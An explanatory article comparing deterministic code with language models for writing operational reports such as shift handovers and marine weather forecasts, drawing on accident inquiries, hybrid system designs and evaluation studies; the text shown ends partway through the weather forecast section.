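# When to use deterministic code rather than language models for operational reports

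## What operational reports are and two ways to write them

An operational report describes the state of a system, patient, place or task so that someone can act on that information. Examples include shift summaries, weather bulletins, hospital handover notes, incident reports and regulatory returns. Some are written every few hours, others only after something has happened. People have long written these reports by hand or used computer programs to fill them in from databases. Organisations now also use language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which produce text one piece at a time from learned probabilities. Database-filling programs and language models fail in different ways, and the choice between them depends on what goes into the report and what its reader will do with it.

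The reader of an operational report often makes decisions without seeing the underlying data. For example, an incoming crew may start a pump because the handover sheet lists it as ready. HSE, the British regulator for workplace safety, defines the goal of a shift handover as the accurate and reliable communication of task-relevant information, and it traces many accidents to failed handovers. In 1983, the Sellafield nuclear site discharged highly radioactive waste liquor into the sea because communication between shifts failed. The public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster found that a failed handover was one of many causes. Operators had started a pump without knowing that it was out of service. HSE wants handovers to be face to face, with the incoming crew cross-checking what they hear, so even a perfect written report is not enough on its own.

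### One night at a pump station

As an invented example, a pump station has two pumps and a night shift from midnight to 08:00. Its log for one night holds three timestamped events and a note the operator typed.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 02:14 | Pump 1 tripped on high motor temperature (96 °C) |
| 02:21 | Pump 2 started |
| 05:40 | Pump 1 reset |
| 06:10 | Operator's note: "P1 bearing still grinding after reset. Leave it off till maintenance have had a look." |

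Deterministic code is a program that gives the same output every time it gets the same input. It makes a report in three steps. A query fetches the rows that belong to the shift, a calculation works out what the log does not hold directly, and a template (fixed wording with slots) takes in the results. In simplified form:

```
rows   = query(log, start="00:00", end="08:00")
trip   = find(rows, "Pump 1 tripped")
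backup = find(rows, "Pump 2 started")
reset  = find(rows, "Pump 1 reset")

gap    = minutes(backup.time - trip.time)
status = "AVAILABLE" if reset.time > trip.time else "OUT OF SERVICE"

print(f"Pump 1 tripped at {trip.time}. Pump 2 started {gap} minutes later.")
print(f"Pump 1 at end of shift: {status}.")
```

The program prints:

> Pump 1 tripped at 02:14. Pump 2 started 7 minutes later. Pump 1 at end of shift: AVAILABLE.

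Both numbers are right. The last word could wreck a pump, because no line of the program touches the note.

A language model starts from a prompt, which here would contain the log and an instruction to summarise it for the next crew. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook, describe what follows. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "So long and thanks for", their illustration gives "all" 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The system then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process until the text is complete. From the pump station's log a model might produce this:

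> Pump 1 tripped at 02:14 on high motor temperature and Pump 2 took over at 02:21. Pump 1 was reset at 05:40 but its bearing is still grinding, so leave Pump 1 off. Maintenance will inspect it this morning.

This report is much better than the other one, except for its last sentence, which the log doesn't support. If the crew believed that sentence, they would not call maintenance.

How often such a sentence appears depends partly on temperature, a number T that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. The model first gives every candidate token w a score s(w). Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* give the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities:

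P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

The sum runs over all candidate tokens v. Suppose the model has just written "Maintenance", and at T = 1 the next token is "should" with probability 60%, "must" with 25% and "know" with 15%. The first two lead towards an instruction, and the third towards the invented claim. The chance of "know" falls to about 5% at T = 0.5 and rises to about 23% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the system picks "should" every time, which is called greedy decoding.

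*Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) notes that sharply peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text, so developers do not set the temperature T to zero everywhere. Some leading models also no longer let users choose zero. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page gives 1.0 as the only temperature users may set for that model, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit temperature altogether for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Where users can still choose zero, the output may vary slightly because of how servers group and process requests.

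### Five terms for what can go wrong

A *fabrication*, which many writers call a hallucination, is a statement in a report that its source data does not support. One example is "Maintenance know about the fault." Code can also produce fabrications. The log records only that the pump was reset, but the code reports it as available because a programmer decided, perhaps years earlier, to treat reset pumps as available.

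An *omission* is a fact that the report should contain but doesn't. The template program, for example, omitted the operator's warning. Whether something counts as an omission depends on who will use the report. The model left out the 96 °C reading, which a maintenance engineer might want but a pump operator might not.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) measured both errors in data-to-text generation, the task of turning structured data into prose. Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) turned sets of one to nine short facts into a sentence or a few in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. The two largest models added unsupported information in 0.6–0.7% of outputs and missed a source fact in 0.3–0.5%. For the smallest models, the rates were 3.6–12.8% and 7.1–9.7%. If the large models' rates carried over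 to a pump station with three shifts a day, about seven reports a year would contain an invention and three to five would lack a fact. The real rates could be higher, because another language model marked the outputs and was more lenient than the human annotators.

In one case, the researchers changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and told the models to preserve every value exactly. Llama 4 Scout, a mid-sized model, instead wrote the true date, 1620. A similar correction in a shift report would be dangerous, because a reading that looks wrong is often the reason someone needs the report.

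*Reproducibility* means that the same input always produces the same report. The template program is reproducible by construction. The model may mention maintenance on one run and leave it out on the next. Such differences are called output drift.

*Provenance* is the recorded link from a statement to its source. In the code's report, "02:14" came from the time column of the first row, and the program can print the row number beside it. A model can also attach row numbers, but it generates them the same way it generates the rest of the text. Code can check that a cited row exists, but a person has to check whether the row supports the sentence.

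*Auditability* is the ability to trace how each statement in a report was produced. Suppose the day crew starts Pump 1, the bearing seizes and an investigator wants to know where "AVAILABLE" came from. With the log as it stood that morning and the right version of the program, the investigator can rerun the report and find the faulty line in minutes. The rerun proves little if either has changed since. For the model's report, the investigator can recover the prompt, the model's version and the output if the station saved them, but no line in the model corresponds to the sentence about maintenance.

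### Repeatable and correct

Reproducibility does not guarantee accuracy, though people who argue for code sometimes speak as if it did. The template program will print "AVAILABLE" for that night's log every time it runs. If the log stores its times in UTC and the programmer forgot about British Summer Time, the query will start an hour late every summer night, and the day crew's report will omit anything that happened between midnight and one o'clock. Stale data has a similar effect. If the program works from a copy of the log made at 05:00, the report will omit the later reset however often the program runs.

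In autumn 2020, for example, an automated process in England carried positive COVID-19 results from laboratories into the daily public figures and the contact tracing system. Some of the Excel files exceeded their size limit and did not load. Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reported that 15,841 cases were missing from the daily figures over eight days. Rerunning the process on the same files would have omitted the same cases.

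The delay did less harm than it might have. To study its effects on people's health, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) compared the affected cases with others from the same days. Contact tracing took six days to complete instead of three. Infections were somewhat more common among some of the people further down the chain, at 7.9% against 5.9%, but they found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths. The patients had received their own test results as normal.

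Because code repeats the same error in every report, a lasting fix is more likely. Once somebody notices the error, one correction removes it from every later report, and a test can stop it from coming back. But somebody has to notice it first, and readers have little reason to check a report that looks the same every morning.

A language model's output can also be repeatable and still be wrong. Kochelka and colleagues used greedy decoding when they had the models turn facts into sentences, so random sampling did not cause the errors they counted there. If "know" had been the most likely token after "Maintenance", a model at temperature zero would have produced the false sentence every time.

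### The general case for each

The first reason to use code is that engineers can test it more reliably. An engineer can run the pump station program on data for a hundred made-up nights and check every value it prints. The program will keep passing those tests unless someone changes it or the data format. Testing a model on the same hundred nights only gives an estimate of how often it makes errors.

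The difference shows most clearly in arithmetic. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026) compared ways of writing nightly sleep summaries from wearable-device data, using 280 nights of records and six models. In one design, code did all the comparing and selecting, and a model only phrased the result. In the other designs, a single prompt asked the model to do everything. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, 0.4% of the numbers were wrong or unsupported in the first design, compared with 24.2% when the model did the whole job and 14.9% when its prompt also included worked examples and ready-made tables. In a typical mistake, a summary said someone's sleep was 1 hour 38 minutes below average when the true gap was 1 hour 9 minutes. Newer models have replaced Sonnet 4.6 and may well subtract better, but ordinary code already subtracts correctly and costs very little to run.

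Cost is the weaker part of the argument. The most expensive of these designs cost about five cents a night, so a pump station with three shifts would spend less than $60 a year. Cost matters more to a company that sends millions of summaries, and speed matters more when someone is waiting for the answer. The software engineer Will Larson started out believing that a model with the right tools could handle any workflow, but concluded in *Building an internal agent* that some problems are "vastly simpler, cheaper, and faster to solve with software". OpenAI sells models, but *Using GPT-5.6* gives developers similar advice. It recommends programs, which the model may write, for filtering, joining, aggregation and validation, and direct model calls for judgments about meaning. It also warns that the model's final message can omit a required field even when the program returns the correct records.

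The first argument for using a model is that it can connect an operator's note with the status of the pump, even if nobody foresaw the note's wording. A template with one more slot can copy the note into the report word for word, and many stations should add that slot. But the report would then contain "AVAILABLE" above a warning to leave the pump off, and the reader would have to spot the contradiction. On a site where operators type forty notes a shift, copying them all would also leave the reader without a summary. Rules that search for phrases don't help much either, because a rule for "leave it off" misses "don't run P1" and "keep isolated".

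The short program above also has no rule for a night when Pump 1 trips twice or Pump 2 fails to start. Programmers can add such rules one at a time, usually after such a night has occurred. A language model given the log will produce an account of the unforeseen night, but the account may be wrong.

A maintenance engineer and a duty manager need differently worded reports of the same night, and a language model can write both from one log. It can also write them in languages for which nobody would pay for templates, such as Upper Sorbian, which has around 25,000 speakers. In tests by Kochelka and colleagues, the large models averaged 4.85 out of 5 for faithfulness to the data in Upper Sorbian, compared with 4.97 in English, although their Upper Sorbian read much less naturally. The inputs were tidy facts, however, so the scores don't measure how well a model handles a hurried note about a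 bearing.

A hybrid system uses both methods in one report, with code supplying some fields and a model supplying the others. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) divides shift logs this way, field by field. At the pump station, code could supply the times and the seven-minute gap, while a model could compare the operator's note with the status line and flag the conflict.

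## Industrial shift logs: dividing the work between code and model

The shift-log system that Microsoft's engineers described on 19 June 2026 started as a single prompt. They gave a language model the full log of a shift and asked for a summary in JSON, a text format that labels each value with a name, or key, so that other programs can read it. A schema, a formal list of the keys and types of value that a document must have, set out the sections that the incoming crew, a compliance dashboard and the audit trail depended on.

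The team had a working demonstration within days, and its summaries looked convincing to a casual reader. Then the engineers ran an automatic check. All of the outputs were valid JSON, but none contained every required section with something in it. Some sections lacked their subfields and others held an empty list. A section could appear in one summary and vanish from the next, and the engineers found no pattern in it. For the pump station, such a summary might look like this:

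```
{
  "events": [
    {"time": "02:14", "text": "Pump 1 tripped"},
    {"time": "02:21", "text": "Pump 2 started"}
  ],
  "pending_tasks": [],
  "expected_conditions": []
}
```

This document is valid JSON, but its list of pending tasks is empty even though the operator wanted maintenance to look at Pump 1.

### How an incoming crew reads a gap

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. People wrote the logbook there, but the case shows how a crew can interpret missing information. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), an operator on the night shift had begun filling a unit with flammable liquid to restart it after maintenance. The operator filled a tower until its level gauge read 99%, although the procedure called for 50%. The true level was 13 feet, four feet above the top of the gauge's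 range. One of the two high-level alarms failed to sound, and nobody logged the failure because nobody noticed it.

The night operator did not mark off the completed steps on the start-up procedure and left about an hour early. The control room logbook had one line about the start-up: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." The day operator took this to mean that only the tower held liquid, but the night shift had also filled the heat exchangers and piping. The day shift then restarted the feed into a tower that was already too full.

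CSB describes many other failures that day, including a faulty gauge and a shortage of experienced staff, so a complete log might not have prevented the explosion. The logbook entry contained nothing false, but it left gaps that the day operator filled with a reasonable guess. An empty list under "pending tasks" is arguably worse than a vague entry, because readers may take it to mean that nothing is pending. HSE notes that most accidents after failed handovers involved planned maintenance, which is also when a crew can least rely on its memory of the equipment.

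### Sorting the fields

Microsoft's engineers listed every output field in a spreadsheet beside its source in the log, rather than trying to fix the prompt. They checked whether each field matched a value in the log one to one. Timestamps, entry IDs, and the severity and description entered by the operator all did. Other fields needed interpretation, such as what type of event an entry described, whether a problem was still active at the end of the shift, and which follow-up tasks a handover note implied.

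The exercise took hours, and more than half of the fields had a direct source. The engineers recorded the results in a registry file that marks each field as `deterministic` or `llm_required`. Code copies the `deterministic` fields, and no model may supply them. The engineers classified the fields using the schema's definitions and did not check the results with people who run such shifts.

It is better to check whether a fixed rule can copy or calculate a value from the log than to apply the test literally. For example, the pump station's log does not contain the seven-minute interval between Pump 1's trip and Pump 2's start, so a literal reading would leave it to the model even though code can calculate it.

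Cheng and colleagues measured what happens when such rule-based steps go to a model. In their sleep summaries, where code did the analysis and a model only wrote the text, 0.7% of the numbers were wrong or unsupported on average across six models. They then handed over one step at a time:

| Step given to a model | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparing the night with earlier nights | 16.9% of numbers wrong or unsupported |
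| Choosing which measurement to report | 65.8% of summaries broke the selection rule |
| Deciding which causes the records support | 24.5% of summaries named an unsupported cause |
| Preparing the facts for the writing model | 4.8% of numbers wrong or unsupported |

The last row is the most surprising. Code had already done all the analysis, but errors came back just because one model repackaged the results for another. The figures for selection and causes measure agreement with the app's own rules, which may not pick the information a sleeper most needs. But if an organisation has such rules and wants its reports to follow them, code will apply them every time.

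The sorting also depends on how people keep the log. If the pump station's logging screen had a drop-down list for the type of fault, code could copy the selected value. But the operator would have one more box to fill in at six in the morning, and a tired operator may pick the first option.

### The four passes

The registry determined the design of the new system, which builds each summary in four passes.

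In the first pass, code copies every deterministic field from the log, merges the entries into one timeline and keeps the raw records. A test can then check that every record has the same severity in the output as in the input.

In the second pass, the model receives the log and the timeline and answers only the questions the registry leaves to it. It decides which section of the summary each entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need interpretation. Each answer includes the ID of the log entry it refers to.

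The third pass is the guarded merge, in which code uses those IDs to combine the model's answers with the log. In simplified form, for one section:

```
for entry_id in model_routing["equipment_problems"]:
    source = log[entry_id]
    answer = model_fields[entry_id]
    record = {
        "log_entry_id":   entry_id,
        "timestamp":      source["event_time"],
        "description":    source["description"],
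        "severity":       source["severity"],
        "classification": answer["classification"],
        "identifier":     answer["identifier"],
    }
```

Suppose the operator's note about the bearing is entry 204, and the operator left its severity at the default, "low". The model returns the two fields it should supply, but it also adds two that it wasn't asked for and shouldn't supply.

| Field | In the log | From the model | In the report |
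|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 06:10 | | 06:10 |
| Description | "P1 bearing still grinding after reset. Leave it off till maintenance have had a look." | "Bearing noise on Pump 1, maintenance informed." | The operator's words |
| Severity | low | high | low |
| Classification | | mechanical fault | mechanical fault |
| Identifier | | Pump 1 | Pump 1 |

The invented claim about maintenance cannot reach the report, because the code never reads a description from the model. The system also logs both rejected values as violations, so engineers can see how often the model's output breaks the rules.

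The same rule discards the model's "high", which was arguably the better value. The report should still use the source value, since the severity field records what the operator chose. But disagreements like this are useful to the crew, and only engineers will look in a violation log. A line under the record could show that the description seems more serious than the recorded severity.

Another weakness of the merge in Microsoft's published code is that it doesn't check for entries the model leaves out. The program stops if the model makes up an ID, because the log has no such entry, but it keeps running if the model omits entry 204. The loop never reaches that entry, so the warning about the bearing is missing from the section, although the raw records from the first pass still contain it. One more line of code, comparing the IDs in the log with the IDs that the model assigned to a section,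 would catch the omission.

In the fourth pass, the model links the conclusions of the finished summary to log entries and gives a confidence level for each link. Microsoft calls this the newest and least validated part of the system. Its links are weaker than those from the merge, where code copies the entry's ID directly into the record.

### From 0% to 100%

The engineers tested the new system on 15 synthetic shift logs, which they had made to cover different log structures. At first, it filled all the required sections in seven of the 15 summaries (47%). When the engineers compared the failures with the properties of the logs, they found that every failure occurred because the operator had logged no system conditions during the shift.

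Sections stayed empty for three reasons:

- **Nothing to route.** The model correctly assigned no entries to a section. The merge would write "nothing to report" only if the log contained other entries that confirmed it, and on these nights there were none.
- **Nothing logged.** The operator had entered nothing at all, and the system had no way to distinguish an uneventful shift from a fault in its own processing.
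- **No follow-ups.** The model returned an empty list when asked for follow-up tasks, and the merge passed the empty list on.

When a section has nothing to report, code now records that, because requiring the model to write something in every section would have encouraged it to invent content. If the log contains no conditions, the code adds an entry with the shift's start time that describes what the system examined and did not find. If there are no follow-ups, the entry gives the number of conditions and the length of the handover note that the system reviewed. A separate part of the output lists whether each section has content. These changes raised the score to 73% (11 logs) and then to 100%.

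*EpiGuard* (2026) describes a similar rule in an early-warning system for infectious disease. The system has separate report templates for absent, sparse and abundant evidence, and only the template for abundant evidence has forecast fields. A model therefore has no forecast field to fill for a district with three reported cases. Before printing, code checks the fields and returns an error naming any invalid field.

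When a log has no entries, the report should say "the operator logged no conditions" rather than "no conditions occurred", because operators can miss conditions, as the unnoticed alarm at Texas City shows.

### Presence and truth

The 100% score measures how many sections exist and have content, not whether their statements are true. Microsoft gives no figure for how often the model put an entry in the right section or classified it correctly, which are the decisions the system leaves to the model.

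The sample of 15 logs is also small, and the engineers fixed the system using the same logs on which they scored it. Even 15 successes on 15 new logs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 18%. However, the sample hardly matters for this measure, because code now writes an entry wherever a section would otherwise be empty. Going by Microsoft's description of the fixes, even a model that assigned no entries to any section might well score 100%. The score also held when the engineers switched to a different model. This mostly shows that the same code was still filling empty sections, although the engineers took it as evidence that the division of work suits any model.

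Microsoft maintains that readers can always tell "nothing to report" from a system failure. This is right for a shift without log entries, since code can count entries reliably, but doubtful for follow-ups, which the model has to identify. If the model overlooks the second half of the note about the bearing and returns an empty list, the report would state that the system had reviewed one condition and an 85-character handover note and had identified no follow-ups. That would be true, but a crew would read it as an all-clear. Printing the full handover note beneath the entry would let the crew see the mistake. The system should also treat a missing answer from the model differently from an explicit "none".

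The result is much stronger for copied fields, which matched the source in every test and should also match it in real logs if the log format doesn't change. These fields make up more than half of the report, including the times and severities an investigator would look at first. Dividing the work also added little overhead. The four-pass system took about as long to build as the prototype and makes two model calls per summary instead of one.

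### Would a stricter output format have been enough?

Model providers offer schema-constrained output, a simpler remedy for missing sections. At each step, software works out which tokens could still lead to a document that fits the schema. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the severity field must be "low", "medium" or "high", and the model would otherwise write "urgent" with probability 50%, "high" with 30% and "low" with 20%. With "urgent" excluded, the chance of "high" rises to 30/50, or 60%, and that of "low" to 40%. The field is certain to contain a permitted word, but if the correct value is "high", it will be wrong 40% of the time.

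OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* distinguishes this feature from the older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but not particular keys, so sections can be missing. Microsoft does not specify which setting its prototype used. An enforced schema would have guaranteed the keys unless the model refused the request or reached its length limit, and requiring at least one item per list would have prevented empty lists. So the single prompt could probably have scored close to 100% on Microsoft's check without the four passes.

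Requiring the model to list at least one item under "equipment problems" would have risked invented problems on quiet nights, when there were none to report. OpenAI warns that models can hallucinate when forced to fit unrelated input to a schema. Developers can allow an empty value to avoid this, but the model could then also leave the field empty on a busy night, which is how the prototype failed.

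Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks with and without schema enforcement. All five produced output that fitted the schema on every task with enforcement, compared with 11 to 14 tasks without it. The content often improved as well. For example, two models that had written the prices on a receipt as text gave correct numbers under enforcement.

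Schema enforcement left other errors in place. One task needed two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, which the schema allowed because it required at least one action. Another model produced both under enforcement and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". The email would also have passed a check for non-empty sections.

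Larger models make fewer errors of this kind, but they still make them. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from texts into a given schema. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema in more than 99.9% of cases, but every value was right in only 48.6%. GLM-4.7, the most accurate model on individual values, got 83.0% of them right. In one case, a meeting transcript gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35 and a model wrote "25 to 35", an error that a schema check would not catch.

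These scores understate what models can do. The benchmark counted "United States" as wrong where the answer key had "American", and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could. They also work for JigsawStack, which entered its own extraction model. Their comparison of enforced and unenforced schemas is less open to these objections because both were scored the same way. On 115 meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points across the three models they tried.

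The November measurements in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) are consistent with this. They cover tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program. Enforcing the schema did not improve accuracy for models that already got the format right. For Qwen3-8B, which often got the format wrong, it raised the rate of valid formatting by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5.

Large schemas also cause problems. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that providers' enforcement modes reject some schemas and can lower accuracy on others. With a 369-field schema for company filings, no output was valid, with or without enforcement. Enforcement makes the model complete the whole structure, including difficult parts it could skip when working from an ordinary prompt.

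Constrained output is therefore more useful inside the second pass than as a replacement for the four passes, because the second pass has few questions and a small schema. The schema could list the log's entry IDs as required keys, each with a short list of permitted sections, so the model would have to assign entry 204 to a section. That would close the gap in the merge, though the model could still choose the wrong section. The schema would change with every shift, and OpenAI notes that the first request with a new schema takes longer, but few crews would notice a short delay in a report they get once a shift.

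### Other hybrid systems

Microsoft published no results for repeated runs on the same log. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, tested repeated runs for statistical reports and found that it matters whether the code or the model chooses the content. In one of their designs, a model picked findings and numbers from a table of results, and code printed them in a template. In the other, which they call claim-locked reporting, code first fixed each claim that could be reported, along with its source, numbers, direction and permitted strength of wording, and the model wrote only the connecting text.

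Researchers generated several reports from the same brain-scan results and compared the numbers in them. They measured overlap by dividing the count of numbers common to two reports by the count of all numbers in either. The overlap was 32.3% for reports written freely by a model, 61.1% for a template with model-chosen content, and 98.5% for claim-locked reports. Every number in the template reports came from the data, but the model's selection varied from one report to the next.

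A correct number can also mislead when reported alone. In one of the datasets, 10,041 brain connections differed between obese and normal-weight participants, but only eight still differed after the analysis accounted for body mass index. A model filling a template could include the first figure and leave out the second. Claim-locking combines the two figures into a single claim, so the report has to give both.

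The researchers also had people check 120 clinical trial summaries from each method. The template with model-chosen content reversed the direction of the result in 17 of them, for instance by reporting a decrease as an increase. Free writing did so in 14 and claim-locking in none. Claim-locking had an advantage in this comparison because its code received the correct direction as a label before any writing began. Still, the 17 reversals show that a template can produce a false report when a model chooses its content.

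Microsoft's system falls between the two designs. Code fixes the facts of each record, as in claim-locking, but the model assigns the record to a section. Two runs on the same log could therefore list the bearing under "equipment problems" in one report and "general remarks" in the next. The systems also differ when the model fails. In Fan and colleagues' design, the program produces no report if the model's text lacks a required part. That suits a scientific paper, but a crew starting at 08:00 would be better off with the part that code can supply and a clear notice that the rest is missing.

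Neither system is built to handle contradictory sources, such as the reset and the operator's note at the pump station. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is. In an experiment, participants worked on a task under time pressure and interruptions, then wrote a handover report. The system turned the automatic records and the written report into lists of facts, each labelled with its source. It matched the facts against each other, marked conflicts and removed outdated information. A model then wrote the handover from the result.

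Across 13 such handovers, reports that drew on both sources were more useful than reports from either one alone. A single model call with the same two sources produced similarly useful reports, but with substantially more misinformation. Bishop and colleagues estimated usefulness from how much searching a report would save its reader, without having anyone take over a task. The written reports also contained a good deal of advice on how to proceed, such as "Leave it off till maintenance have had a look". No automatic record held this advice, and the scoring ignored it.

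## Weather forecasts: from rules to language models

Weather services used code to write reports decades before language models arrived. A forecast starts as a computer simulation's hourly values for wind, temperature and other conditions at each point on a grid. A bulletin then describes the important parts in words. Canada automated some of this writing in 1991–92 with a program called FoG (Forecast Generator). *Sublanguage Engineering in the FoG System* (Kittredge, Goldberg and colleagues, 1994) reports that by then FoG was producing 40% of the country's operational marine forecasts, in English and French.

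Forecasters analysed the weather on a graphics workstation, where rules turned their analysis into concepts to report. FoG planned the text in a language-neutral form, then used grammar rules to produce the English and French versions.

To write the rules, the developers studied more than 100,000 words of old forecasts and interviewed people about them. Some decisions concerned single words. Forecasters wrote that winds "strengthen" or "increase", and tended to keep "strengthen" for high speeds, so the developers chose a wind speed above which the rules would use that verb. They had also planned to vary the wording for style, but dropped the idea because forecasters had firm preferences and little liking for free variation.

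They also deliberately left out remarks such as "WINDS HIGHER IN FJORDS", which appeared only occasionally in old forecasts. These remarks depended on deeper reasoning about the weather and took a lot of work to program. Pressure to include some of them grew later, because ships' crews need to know about unexpectedly strong winds in Arctic fjords.

### From wind data to a sentence

SumTime-Mousam (SumTime for short) wrote forecasts for offshore oil rigs in the early 2000s. Computer scientists at the University of Aberdeen built it, and the forecasting company Weathernews used it to produce drafts, which forecasters edited before release. Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, give the wind data behind one morning's forecast, for 5 October 2000:

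| Hour | Direction | Average speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | SSW | 18 |
| 09:00 | S | 16 |
| 12:00 | S | 14 |
| 15:00 | S | 14 |
| 18:00 | SSE | 12 |
| 21:00 | SSE | 10 |
| 00:00 | variable | 6 |

SumTime first selects the data to report. It approximates the series with straight lines and keeps the points where the trend changes, so it can describe a steady decline over several hours in one phrase. It then chooses words, such as "backing" for a wind that shifts anticlockwise. Finally, it joins the phrases into a sentence using the grammar of marine forecasts.

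The human forecaster on duty that day had selected three points: a south-southwesterly wind of 16–20 knots at 06:00, a shift to south-southeast, and a light variable wind at midnight. Given the same three points, SumTime's second and third steps produced this:

> SSW 16-20 GRADUALLY BACKING SSE THEN BECOMING VARIABLE 10 OR LESS BY MIDNIGHT

Much simpler rules also work. One of the forecasters gave the Aberdeen team a flowchart for writing wind forecasts, which Reiter and Belz later followed by hand as a comparison. Leaving out special cases, it amounts to this:

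```
write the first row's direction and a 5-knot speed range
for each later row, compare with the values last written:
    if the direction differs by 45° or more,
    or differs at all and the speed is above 15 knots:
        write "veering" or "backing", the direction and the time
        (and the speed range, if speed differs by 5 knots or more)
    otherwise, if the speed differs by 5 knots or more:
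        write "becoming", the speed range and the time
```

For 5 October, these rules start with "SSW 16-21". At 09:00 the wind has shifted to the south and still blows at 16 knots, so they add "backing S". At 18:00 the wind is south-southeasterly, but at 12 knots a shift of 22.5° is too small to count. The rules ignore that shift but add "becoming 10-15" because the speed has fallen by six knots. The text therefore omits the south-southeasterly wind, which the human forecaster included. A rig manager who needs to know about that shift can ask for a different threshold.

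### What readers preferred

Ehud Reiter, who led the work on SumTime, describes its reader study in his lecture slides *NLG Evaluation*. The team took five sets of weather data for which five different forecasters had written forecasts. For each set it prepared three texts: the human forecast, SumTime's forecast, and a hybrid in which SumTime worded the content the human forecaster had selected. Just over 70 regular readers of marine forecasts saw two of the three texts for each set. They said which was easier to read, which was more accurate and which was more appropriate, or answered that the two were the same.

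| Compared with the human text | Preferred the computer's version | Preferred the human version | Same | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime: more appropriate | 43% | 27% | 30% | 0.021 |
| SumTime: more accurate | 51% | 33% | 15% | 0.011 |
| SumTime: easier to read | 41% | 36% | 23% | >0.1 |
| Hybrid: more appropriate | 38% | 28% | 34% | >0.1 |
| Hybrid: more accurate | 45% | 36% | 19% | >0.1 |
| Hybrid: easier to read | 51% | 17% | 33% | <0.0001 |

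The p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if readers had no real preference. The team had hypothesized in advance that SumTime's texts were more appropriate and that the hybrids were easier to read. Because it was testing two hypotheses, it required a p value below 0.025 for each, and both results met that threshold. Reiter does not count the accuracy result as significant, despite its low p value, because the team had not predicted it.

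The clearest finding is therefore that readers found the code's wording much easier to read than the forecasters' when the facts were the same. *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) attributes this to consistency. Human forecasters differed in which words they used and what they meant by them, so the team gave SumTime fixed rules for turning data into words and avoided any word that forecasters interpreted differently. Phrases for times of day caused particular trouble, although nearly everyone agreed that "by midnight" meant 00:00. Arria, a company for which Reiter has also worked, gives the example of a reader who misunderstands such a phrase and plans to unload a supply boat at 21:00, which is a bad time to do it.

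The study covered only five weather situations, and the team did not randomise the order of the texts. Preferences can also mislead. Reiter mentions a hospital experiment in which staff preferred graphs but made better decisions from written summaries. Still, the study is evidence that reports from code need not read worse than reports from people.

### The Shipping Forecast experiment

In December 2025, researchers from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, and Amazon Web Services reported on an attempt to write the Shipping Forecast with Amazon's models. The BBC has broadcast this bulletin for a century. It covers 31 sea areas for the next 24 hours, and its format is strict. Forecasters give wind direction on an eight-point compass, wind strength on the Beaufort scale, and visibility in one of four categories. They must describe significant weather in at most five words.

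Steele, Man and colleagues (2025) compared two approaches in *The Promising Potential of Vision Language Models*. The first used a vision language model, which accepts images and video as well as text. They turned the forecast for each sea area into a one- or two-second video, with frames showing the weather hour by hour, and paired it with the text the Met Office had issued. They collected about 1,500 pairs from three months of forecasts, using about 70% to train the model and the rest to adjust and test it.

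The second approach used an ordinary language model without further training. Code first turned the grid data into text, sorting the values into the categories of the Shipping Forecast. The model received this text with instructions and 21 examples.

To score the results, the researchers counted words that matched the meteorologists' text exactly. Precision is the share of the generated words that match, and recall is the share of the meteorologist's words that the model reproduced. F1 combines the two:

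F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a meteorologist wrote "Southwest 4 to 6, increasing 7 later", which is seven words if each number counts as one. Three possible outputs would score as follows:

| Generated text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest 4 to 6 | 100% | 57% | 73% |
| Southwest 4 to 6, rising 7 later | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Southwest 4 to 6, increasing 9 later | 86% | 86% | 86% |

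The first output contains no wrong words but omits the stronger wind. The second and third outputs get the same score, although the second means the same as the original and the third forecasts a severe gale.

The two models achieved these results:

| | Language model: precision | recall | F1 | Vision model: precision | recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea state | 78% | 73% | 75% | 89% | 44% | 59% |
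| Visibility | 70% | 80% | 75% | 89% | 50% | 64% |
| Weather | 40% | 44% | 42% | 51% | 38% | 44% |
| Wind | 58% | 57% | 57% | 53% | 32% | 40% |
| Average | | | 62% | | | 52% |

The vision model's words about sea state were usually right, but it left out more than half of the words that the meteorologists had used. The missing words could be important to a ship's crew.

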